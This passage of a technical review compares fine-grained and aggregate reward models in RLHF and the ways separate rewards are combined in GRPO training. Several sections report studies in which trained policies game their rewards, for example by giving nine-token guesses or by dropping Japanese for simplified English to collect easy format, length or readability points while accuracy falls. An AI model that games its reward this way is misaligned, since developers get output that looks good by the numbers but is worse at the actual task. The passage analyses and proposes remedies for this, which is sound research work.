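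The coarse model predicted new ratings better than the fine-grained model, even when both had trained on the same number of pictures. A fixed budget puts the fine-grained model at a further disadvantage. If every label costs the same, 1,200 labels cover 1,200 pictures with one overall rating each, but only 100 pictures with 12 attributes each. The fine-grained model also needs overall ratings to learn its weights. Cheaper attribute labels wouldn't be enough to reverse the result, because the coarse model also predicted better with equal numbers of pictures.

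Even the coarse model was a weak predictor. No model scored a randomly chosen good picture above a randomly chosen bad one much more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Collins and colleagues offer several possible reasons the extra labels didn't help. The overall ratings may have been a poor target, since someone might want a photorealistic owl for a presentation but not for a T-shirt, and averaging over uses hides the difference. PaLI's judgments may not match what people see. A weighted sum may also be too simple, for example if distortion ruins a realistic portrait but suits an abstract design. Or the attributes may add nothing useful to an overall rating.

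To avoid relying on the averaged ratings, the team generated new pictures and picked 194 pairs on which the two reward models strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair. They chose the coarse model's higher-scoring picture 25.6% of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the remaining 49.5% of the time. The coarse model predicted the old ratings better, but this gave it no visible advantage in choosing new pictures.

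People also compared the pairs on individual qualities such as distortion and brightness. They judged the coarse model's choice more distorted in 36.9% of votes and the fine-grained model's choice more distorted in 31.8%. Collins and colleagues call the signals for distortion and brightness strong, but the distortion gap is only about 30 votes out of 582. Even if every vote were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

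### When the right attributes are known

Nobody knew which attributes the raters had in mind, so Collins and colleagues ran a second experiment with an artificial target. They wrote a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about whether a picture was photorealistic, then whether it was visually compelling, then whether it was chaotic. PaLI again answered the questions, and its answers determined whether the picture counted as good or bad.

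This time, a fine-grained model that learned the three attributes in the tree predicted the verdict better than a coarse model that learned only from the verdict. One likely reason is that the attribute labels show which question a picture failed, which "bad" alone doesn't. Adding attributes that weren't in the tree helped little, and a model that learned only those attributes did much worse.

The result with the wrong attributes was poor because the separate scores left out a quality that mattered, which also explains the damage Wu and colleagues saw when they removed their relevance reward.

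Even with the right attributes, the predictions were imperfect. The researchers suspect that the fixed numerical summaries of the pictures, which all their reward models took as input, had lost some necessary detail. The setup also favoured fine-grained labels in a way that real feedback wouldn't, because PaLI's judgments defined both the attributes and the target. If PaLI misjudged a picture as photorealistic, the attribute label and the target contained the same error and so still agreed.

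### What separate judgments cost

Collins and colleagues' budget calculation assumes that every label costs the same, but their own comparisons with human raters took very different amounts of time. The last column below is the writer's calculation of the time spent per definite answer, which is the average time divided by the share of votes that weren't "unsure".

| Which picture is better, or more... | Seconds per vote | Unsure | Seconds per definite answer |
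|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 52.7 | 49.5% | 104 |
| Distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% | 82 |
| Photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% | 31 |
| Bright | 18.4 | 43.6% | 33 |
| Visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% | 45 |
| Captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% | 54 |
| Chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% | 92 |
| Disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% | 114 |
| Funny | 12.8 | 98.6% | 914 |

Getting a definite answer about photorealism took less than a third as long as getting one about overall preference. A definite answer about humour took 15 minutes, presumably because few of the pictures were funny. High uncertainty may therefore come from the pictures rather than from a badly worded question or careless raters, but the developer still has to pay for the votes.

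Judging all eight attributes took 186 seconds per pair, only about 3.5 times as long as answering the overall question. Asking for details doesn't always add time, since Wu and colleagues' workers took as long to compare whole answers as to mark individual errors.

Two raters can both be certain and still disagree about which picture to choose, and the table can't show how often that happened. Later work adds little about agreement, partly because so many researchers replaced the annotators with models. However, *Rich Human Feedback for Text to Image Generation* (2024) presents a dataset of 18,000 images on which people marked the places that looked implausible. Researchers could use labels like these to run a version of the first experiment without PaLI's possible misjudgments.

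### Does a reward for every token help?

Feedback can also locate errors more precisely without sorting them into types. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this at the level of single tokens. An editor improves a poor response with as few changes as possible, instead of comparing two unrelated responses. In one example, the response lists the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust as oxygen, silicon and iron, and the editor replaces iron with aluminum. People could do this editing, but the experiment used Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic.

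The reward model gives every token $t$ its own score $r_t$, and the score of a response with $T$ tokens is the average:

$$R = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Training uses the ordinary pairwise loss, with the edited response as the winner. If both versions are equally long and the words they share score the same in both, only the changed words affect the loss. Training then raises the score of "aluminum" and lowers that of "iron" without anyone labeling individual words.

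Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with PPO. Claude then compared its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Reward model's data | How often the policy gets a reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | Once per response | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited responses | Once per response | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited responses | Every token | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

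The last two rows come closest to testing density alone, and they differ by 0.4 points, much less than the margin of error. Xu and colleagues nevertheless take this difference as a sign that token-level rewards are important. Their data are consistent with a gain of a few points from density, no gain, or a small loss.

The editing seems to have helped more, with a gain of 4.7 points, but the researchers took the 46.5% figure from an earlier paper instead of training that policy themselves. The judge was also from the same model family as the editor, so it may have favoured answers that resembled the editor's output.

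Token-level training reached its best performance in two hours, while ordinary RLHF took four. This fits the 2023 toxicity experiment, where sentence-level rewards also sped up learning. But the token-level policy differed from ordinary RLHF in both the data and the density of the rewards, so either could explain the shorter training time.

With this method, the reward can favour long or short answers depending on the overall level of the token scores, which the pairwise loss doesn't determine. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this side effect. Adding 0.1 to every token's score raises both answers' averages by 0.1 and leaves the loss unchanged. But in PPO each token receives its own score, so before any discounting, the same shift adds 30 points to the total for a 300-token answer and only 10 for a 100-token one.

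*TLCR* (2024) reports more consistent gains from token-level rewards. It trains a model to tell good tokens from bad ones and uses that model's confidence as a continuous reward for each token. According to the paper, this beats both sequence-level rewards and token rewards limited to +1, 0 or −1. The comparison with sequence-level rewards changes the source of the reward as well as its density, so the gain can't be attributed to density alone.

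### Separate qualities and overoptimization

A summed reward might resist reward hacking better than an aggregate reward model, because a policy has to do well on several named qualities and can't rely on one quirk of a neural network. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, tested this with best-of-$n$ sampling. They had a language model score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including factuality, relevance and level of detail, and added length as a fourteenth. They then fitted a weight $\lambda_k$ for each feature score $r_k$ so that the sum predicted which response people preferred:

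$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k \big(r_k(x,a) - r_k(x,b)\big)\Big)$$

This is the usual Bradley-Terry formula with a summed reward. The preference data determines only 14 weights, whereas training an aggregate reward model adjusts billions.

The scorer was either GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. As a baseline, the team trained an aggregate reward model from the same Flan-T5-XL on the same human comparisons. They used SHP, which consists of replies to online posts, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF as datasets.

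The overoptimization test used an existing reward model, trained on larger and more varied datasets, as the gold standard and the source of preference labels. The team trained each type of reward model on these labels, had it pick the best response from larger and larger sets, and checked whether the gold score rose along with its own. A rank correlation of 1 means the two always rose together. A separate test used reward models trained on real human preferences. Claude 2 compared the response each model picked from a set of 16 with a random one, which gives the win rates below.

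| | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Separate features, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Aggregate reward model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

Scores based on separate features had much higher rank correlations with the gold scores than those from the aggregate reward model. On SHP, the aggregate model's scores were almost uncorrelated with the gold scores. The GPT-3.5 version had an easier test because the team could afford only 16 responses per prompt for it, compared with up to 256 for the others. The Flan-T5 version was tested on the full range and still did well. The gap between its score and the gold score grew as $n$ increased, but more slowly than for the aggregate reward model.

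The reason may be that having few weights leaves little room to fit noise in the preferences. When Go and colleagues trained two copies of each reward model on separate halves of the data, the two copies agreed much more closely for models with separate features than for aggregate models.

Most of the improvement in win rates over the aggregate reward model came from using an existing language model to rate responses, rather than from rating separate qualities. On HH-RLHF, the aggregate reward model had a win rate of 58.8%. Flan-T5 reached 70.7% when it rated only how helpful a response was, and 74.2% with all 14 features, a further gain about as large as the standard error of either Flan-T5 figure. Go and colleagues suspect that the aggregate reward model had too little data. They report the one-question version only for win rates, so separate features may still matter more for overoptimization.

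The fitted weights are also harder to interpret than they look. With Flan-T5 as the scorer, "easy to understand" has a weight of 0.124 and "readability" has a weight of −0.120. These features measure nearly the same thing, so the two weights mostly cancel out. A developer who looked only at the readability weight might conclude that people dislike readable answers.

Go and colleagues did track individual features as $n$ increased, but they used scores from the same language model that supplied the reward. If that model wrongly scored confident answers as factual, greater confidence would raise the factuality score in both training and evaluation. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) divides the reward differently, using a separate preference model for each principle.

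### Attribute labels without separate rewards

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, ran a harder overoptimization test with human attribute labels from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 20,000 responses that people had scored on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The policy and reward models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The policy's prompts came from a dataset that the reward models had not learned from, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on that dataset provided the gold score.

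The first experiment combined the scores of an aggregate reward model and a separately trained attribute model. The gold score rose steadily during PPO, but in best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n$ up to 405, the combination did worse than the aggregate reward model alone.

Zhang and colleagues blame the attribute model, which was trained on relatively little data. Their results support this on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. An attribute model of the same size scored 55.8%, while an aggregate reward model trained on a larger set of preferences scored 64.2%. Adding a separate score can therefore make the total worse if the model that produces it is inaccurate.

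The team then trained a single network with two outputs, one for overall preference and one for the attributes. This joint model gave the best gold scores in both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. It did about as well when the policy received only the overall score as when it received the average of both outputs. The attribute labels seem to have helped by improving what the shared network learned, and the policy didn't need a separate reward for each attribute.

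Zhang and colleagues also prove a relation between the two outputs. Under certain assumptions, including that attribute scores and overall preferences are positively related in the data, a response's average attribute score satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_{\text{overall}}(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $K$ is the number of attributes and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that don't depend on the response. A high overall score therefore guarantees a certain average, provided $c$ is well above zero and $\varepsilon$ isn't too large. But it guarantees nothing about any single attribute, so it still allows lopsided answers.

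The researchers held the responses fixed in this test by keeping only HelpSteer2 responses that also appeared in the aggregate reward model's training data. The joint model still had extra human labels for those responses, and collecting more overall preferences at the same cost might also have helped.

The advantage also depended on the size of the reward model. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and unfamiliar prompts, the joint model still reached a higher gold score, but the aggregate version showed no clear reward hacking for it to prevent.

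### Can a reward model be too accurate?

Two later studies returned to the 2023 question-answering task. *ALaRM* (2024) arranges rewards in a hierarchy and relies on simpler aspects of an answer, which people with limited expertise can judge more reliably than the whole answer. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues asked how accurate the separate reward models need to be.

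Chen and colleagues took reward models from different stages of training, with accuracy ranging from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They used these models to train T5 policies of three sizes, then evaluated the policies with three of the most accurate reward models available. The best policies had learned from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

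A simpler explanation is chance. Each quality had many moderately accurate reward models but only one most accurate model, and the researchers looked for the best result across all of them and many points in training. If the results were noisy, the best one would usually come from a moderately accurate model because there were more of them.

The proposed mechanism isn't consistent across relevance, factuality and completeness either, and an explanation this flexible could fit almost any pattern. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best-performing one gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness.

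Another problem is that the evaluators Chen and colleagues describe as independent are probably Wu and colleagues' reward models, since their accuracies are identical. If so, they were trained on the same labels as the reward models under test. An evaluator that misjudges three in ten sub-sentences is also too inaccurate to detect small differences in relevance.

Other work also supports the general claim. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, although that gap determines how strongly PPO reinforces one response over another. It also doesn't cover the unusual responses that a policy may produce after long training.

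This weakens one argument for fine-grained feedback. Wu and colleagues' separate reward models were more accurate than their aggregate one, but higher accuracy alone doesn't show that they would train a better policy.

### How the comparisons measure up

| Study | Single-score control? | Sub-objectives measured separately? | Evaluator independent of the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, human ratings | Yes, with the same images and at the same budget | Yes, eight image qualities | Yes, people |
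| Collins and colleagues, decision tree | Yes, with the same images | No, one verdict | No, PaLI supplied labels and target |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, with the same edits | No, one win rate | Doubtful, Claude edited and judged |
| Go and colleagues | Yes, with the same preferences | Only by the model that supplied the reward | Yes for win rates, judged by Claude 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, but with fewer human labels | No, one gold score | Yes, a reward model trained on other data |
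| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes | Doubtful, probably trained on the same labels |

Only the first experiment meets all three conditions, and it showed no advantage for fine-grained feedback. But it used the two reward models only to select from finished pictures, not to train an image generator, and its attribute labels came from PaLI.

The studies that did train language models with a single-score control each report only one overall result, which can't show whether performance fell on one sub-objective. The 2023 experiment is therefore still the most direct evidence here that fine-grained rewards can prevent such a loss, even though its evaluators were not independent.

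### Human labels on newer models

The closest recent comparison is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which trained Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. People highlighted spans of a response, and each revision fixed one highlighted span. Each version was paired with the next, so four revisions yielded four training pairs. Llama learned directly from these pairs, without a separate reward model.

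The pairs from stepwise revision worked better than ordinary comparisons between two different responses. Stepwise revision also produced more pairs, 1,303 compared with 277 for each of the other methods. Getting more pairs from the same responses is useful in practice, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from more precise feedback and how much from more training data.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison in which a current model was trained on human fine-grained labels, though one may exist. Zhang and colleagues' paper is recent and uses human attribute scores, but its policy has only 2 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear whether a large model that already makes few obvious errors would gain as much from fine-grained feedback as the small models of 2023 did.

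## What happens when the separate rewards are added back together?

Most training methods need a single number for each response, so developers who score accuracy, relevance and completeness separately usually add the scores together before training. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show that this total can rise while the most important score falls, even when every score measures something people want. OpenAI gave the same kind of explanation for the GPT-4o update. Both papers used rewards from programs and automatic evaluators rather than from people marking errors, but the arithmetic of combining them is the same.

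### Different answers, same total

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used three rewards to train models to solve maths problems. The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are inside the required tags. The length reward is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and falls to 0 at 3,000, the longest response the setup allows.

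When the rewards are added with equal weights, a correct answer that breaks both of the other rules, [1, 0, 0], gets the same total as a wrong answer with the right tags, [0, 1, 0]. Yuan and colleagues call this "profile aliasing". Aliasing alone shouldn't keep a policy from reaching [1, 1, 1], which has the highest total. But tags and length are much easier to get right than the maths, so the policy tends to improve on those first.

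GRPO then reinforces or discourages each response according to its advantage. For response $i$ with total reward $r_i$, that is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the group's average reward and standard deviation. Here is an invented group of four:

| Response | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no tags, too long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
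| Wrong, tagged, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong, tagged, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Wrong, no tags, short | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Training discourages the only correct response as strongly as the wrong one without tags. If the policy later produces only wrong, tagged, short responses, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing about accuracy until it happens to produce a correct answer again.

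Something like this happened in one of the team's runs with equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, and responses became much shorter.

The damage carried over to test problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, averaged 55.9% accuracy on three sets of maths problems before this training and 37.5% after it. But equal weights don't always lower accuracy. The same method raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

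### A model with one hard reward and one easy one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that the easier reward wins in a simplified setting. There is a primary reward, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions, which earn the rewards with these probabilities:

| Action | Both rewards | Correctness only | Brevity only | Neither |
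|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try for nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go for brevity | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Go for correctness | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

$\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance that aiming for correctness earns the correctness reward when it doesn't earn both. Aiming for brevity always earns at least one reward, but aiming for correctness sometimes earns none.

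An aggregation rule $f$ is symmetric if swapping the two rewards leaves the result unchanged, as in a sum with equal weights. The theorem covers every symmetric rule that gives more for one reward than for none, and at least as much for two as for one. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates push the probability of going for brevity towards 1. This holds for any starting policy that gives all three actions a nonzero probability, including one that strongly favours correctness.

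The proof compares the two useful actions side by side. With probability $\eta$, both actions earn both rewards and there is no difference between them. The rest of the time, going for brevity earns one reward for certain, and going for correctness earns one only with probability $\rho$. On average, brevity therefore scores higher by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

Raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage, whatever the other responses in its group score. Brevity therefore also has a higher average advantage than correctness at every stage of training. The remaining steps show that this difference eventually leads the policy to favor brevity. They are needed because GRPO makes larger updates for actions the policy takes often, so a policy that mostly goes for correctness may do so even more at first.

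With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, choosing brevity gets an average total reward of 1.10, and choosing correctness gets 1.01. If people give correctness 90% of the weight, choosing brevity is worth only 0.19 to them, and choosing correctness is worth 0.83. Li and colleagues calculated the path of a policy that starts out choosing correctness 45% of the time and brevity 5% of the time. Its true value rises for a while, then drops as brevity becomes its dominant choice.

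Li and colleagues show that this is reward hacking when $\rho$ times the true weight of correctness exceeds the true weight of brevity, and a fair tradeoff otherwise.

The theorem is also less surprising than it may sound, because aiming for brevity has the higher average total, so any method that maximises the total should learn to do that. An action that reliably earned both rewards, such as writing a short, correct solution, would have the highest total, but the model has no such action.

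### Why a small weight can cancel out

One fix is to give the easy reward less weight, which works in the simplified model if the training method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. When no response can earn both rewards, training favors correctness if the easy reward's weight is less than $\rho$ times the correctness reward's weight.

GRPO's division can undo the fix. Suppose a group has eight wrong responses, two of them short, and brevity has weight $w$. The two short ones score $w$ and the others score 0. The average is $0.25w$ and the standard deviation is $0.433w$, so each short response gets an advantage of

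$$\frac{w - 0.25w}{0.433w} = 1.73$$

The weight cancels out, so brevity counts as much at a weight of 0.001 as at 0.5. One correct response in the group changes this. If correctness has weight 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and one of the six long responses is correct, that response gets an advantage of 2.62 and the short, wrong responses get −0.13. This problem therefore arises mainly on hard prompts, where many groups contain no correct response.

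Li and colleagues calculated how large the secondary weight can be, relative to the primary one, before the policy ends up going for brevity. These figures are for groups of eight and rewards that no response can earn together:

| Success rate $\rho$ | Without the division | GRPO, policy starts out favouring correctness | GRPO, policy starts out favouring brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
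| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A 1 means that any weight smaller than the primary one is safe, and a 0 means that even a ratio of 0.001 fails. On easy prompts, more weights are safe with GRPO than with the method without division. But training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

### How the rules compared in training

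Li and colleagues then trained real models on maths problems with two rewards. In one test, the secondary reward went to responses under 200 tokens, which a developer might want. In the other, it went to negative final answers, a deliberately useless target because only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

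| Reward used in training | Solved, brevity test | Average tokens, brevity test | Solved, negative-answer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Sum with equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Each reward normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Constraint on the secondary reward | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% |
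| Minimum of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

A smaller Qwen model was asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. When trained on correctness alone, it worked out the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens. When trained on the sum of the separate rewards, it made a nine-token guess, writing only that the answer was 1.

In the brevity test, the policy trained on the sum solved far fewer problems than the one trained on correctness alone, but still more than the untrained model. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking by comparing a policy with its starting point, so this result doesn't count as reward hacking under that definition. The untrained model did so badly partly because responses were limited to 512 tokens. Its responses averaged 497 tokens, so most of them were probably cut short.

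Some of these policies did badly even on the reward they were trained to maximise. The single-attempt results in the brevity test let us calculate how the gated policy would have scored on the same rewards. The policy trained on the equal sum averaged 1.21 points out of 2, and the gated policy would have scored 1.14, so guessing earned more. But with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, guessing earned only 0.28, while the gated policy would have earned 0.46. This is what one would expect if GRPO had cancelled the small weight.

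The same weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in the negative-answer test for Qwen3-4B but not for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 4.0% of problems. The team tried secondary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, but it ended up giving almost only negative answers with all of them. Smaller weights only delayed this result.

The collapse can also come late. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested, kept up with correctness-only training for most of the negative-answer run, then dropped to 4.4% accuracy. A KL penalty didn't solve the problem on the two smaller Qwen models, which still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01 and barely learned with a coefficient of 1.

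### Normalising each reward separately

One proposed fix is to standardise each reward before adding, instead of standardising the total. With $r_{ik}$ for the score of response $i$ on reward $k$, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_{ik} - \bar{r}_k}{s_k}$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's average and standard deviation for that reward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proposed this because ordinary GRPO favours whichever reward varies most. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both are 0.71.

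The team trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for translation quality and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the model eventually stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the English in simpler English instead. This was partly because the readability reward gave the English text a near-perfect 0.99. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred this policy's output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the rewards were normalised separately, the figure was 68.8%.

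*GDPO* (2026) uses the same normalisation, then rescales the result across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), GDPO addresses the problem of different reward combinations producing identical advantages, which is Yuan and colleagues' aliasing problem.

Suppose a group of eight responses has one that is correct but untagged, four that are tagged but wrong, and three that are neither correct nor tagged. Ordinary GRPO gives each of the first five an advantage of 0.77. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct response 1.65 and the tagged ones 0.62, before any rescaling. The correct response gets more because fewer responses in this group are correct than tagged.

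This helped in Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 55.9% before training. After training with fixed equal weights, it was 37.5% under GRPO, 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under PPO, which doesn't compare responses within a group. Much of the drop under GRPO therefore came from how it handled the total reward, but accuracy fell under all three methods.

Separate normalisation can also favour the shortcut. If four responses in the group are correct and only one has found the shortcut, the shortcut gets 1.65 because it is rarer, while the correct responses get 0.62. Li and colleagues describe this amplification of rare secondary rewards in their simplified model, and it may be why separate normalisation did no better than addition in their tests.

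A developer who wants accuracy to count double also has to apply that weight after normalising. Doubling the accuracy scores beforehand doubles their standard deviation, so the advantage stays the same.

### Constraints, minimums and diminishing returns

Constraints are meant to keep a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another. Li and colleagues adapted a method by Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) that adds the secondary reward to the primary one with an adjustable weight. The weight rises when fewer than half of the responses earn the secondary reward and falls when more than half do.

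In the brevity test, most responses were soon short enough, and the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps. The policy then learned from correctness alone, but it still ended up writing nine-token guesses. This is good evidence for what Yuan and colleagues call "shortcut lock-in", in which a policy that writes only guesses hardly ever produces a worked solution for training to reinforce.

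This result is much weaker evidence about constraints in general, because Li and colleagues set a minimum for brevity and didn't try one for correctness. They cite *Safe RLHF* (2024) as another constraint method but didn't test it.

The minimum rule scores a response by the lower of its two rewards, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. But a correct answer of 310 tokens gets no reward either, so the policy can learn only from responses that are both short and correct. Guessing is the easiest way to produce some of these, and Qwen3-4B's guesses were right about 20% of the time. The gated policy gave a short, correct answer 33% of the time, so it scored higher under the minimum rule than the policy trained on it.

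A gentler approach, from Zihao Wang and colleagues (2024), passes each score through a log-sigmoid before adding:

$$\sum_k \log \sigma\big(a\,(r_k - c)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a reference level and $a$ sets how sharply the curve bends. Improvements count for less once a score is well above $c$, so a high score can't easily make up for a low one. The even answer from earlier has 0.70 on all three qualities, and the lopsided one has 0.95, 0.30 and 0.95. The lopsided answer has the higher average, but with $a = 4$ and $c = 0.5$ the even answer has the higher combined score, −1.11 compared with −1.48.

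Li and colleagues tested this rule, and it failed in the same way as addition. They point out that this was inevitable because their rewards were all 0 or 1. Each log-sigmoid term could take only two values, so GRPO gave each response the same advantage as a plain sum would. The experiment doesn't count against using the rule on graded scores, where it could make a difference.

### Weights that change during training

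Yuan and colleagues' own remedy is to keep the weighted sum but recalculate the weights as training goes on. For each reward $i$, they track a running average $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar{\mu}$ for the mean of all the running averages, they compute

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

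The function softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, turns any number into a positive one and rises smoothly. $S_i$ is large for a reward that lags behind the others, $V_i$ for one that varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_i$ for one that has stalled or is falling. The constants $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of each effect, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $K$ rewards, the weights are

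$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

Suppose accuracy averages 0.10 while format and length average 0.95. With $k_s = 5$, the first factor alone gives accuracy a weight of 2.61 and the other two 0.20 each. A correct answer that breaks the format and length rules scores 2.61, while a wrong answer that follows them scores 0.39. With equal weights, they would score 1 and 2.

Giving accuracy a larger fixed weight is simpler, but it helped less. When accuracy counted twice as much as each of the other rewards, Qwen3-4B reached 45.9%. At that ratio, a correct answer that breaks both other rules gets the same total reward as a wrong answer that follows them.

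| Qwen3-4B, maths tests | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Adaptive weights raised maths accuracy by 23 points over fixed weights, but the average of the three scores fell by almost 9 points. A developer who chose between the two models by that average would pick the one that is much worse at maths, so adding up scores can hide a failure in evaluation as well as in training.

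The trained model is only about 5 points more accurate than the untrained one, and that gain comes from a single run. Just 30 competition problems determine a third of the accuracy average. The reported settings were also the most accurate of the 12 the team tried on these tests, and two of the others left the model slightly less accurate than before training. The improvement over fixed weights is much better supported, because all 12 settings beat fixed weights by at least 16 points.

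Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite their sources. In one case, the model cited a passage containing the right answer, Rob Davies, but its response described a government department and never named him. For Llama-3.1-8B, using adaptive instead of fixed weights raised correctness from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4.

In open-ended conversation, with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the gain was only about half a point. The three scores tended to rise together, which left little imbalance to correct. The evaluation used the same reward model as the training.

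Adaptive weighting gives more weight to qualities with low scores, regardless of how much those qualities matter. A minor quality that lags because it is hard to improve therefore gains weight. Developers can multiply the weights by fixed priorities, but then they have to decide again how important each quality is.

### Paying for secondary qualities only in correct answers

Li and colleagues' remedy is gating, which credits the secondary rewards only when the response earns the primary one. With $R_P$ for the primary reward and $R_k$ for the secondary ones, the gated reward is

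$$R_P \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where each $\lambda_k$ sets how much a secondary reward adds. With one secondary reward and $\lambda = 1$, as in the experiments, gating compares with the other rules like this:

| | Wrong, long | Wrong, short | Correct, long | Correct, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
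| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gating | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Unlike the minimum rule, gating still rewards a long correct answer. Because every wrong answer scores 0, a group with no correct response has no differences for GRPO to magnify. In the simplified model, Li and colleagues prove that gating leads to the correctness action from any starting point, as long as that action sometimes succeeds and the two rewards don't always occur together.

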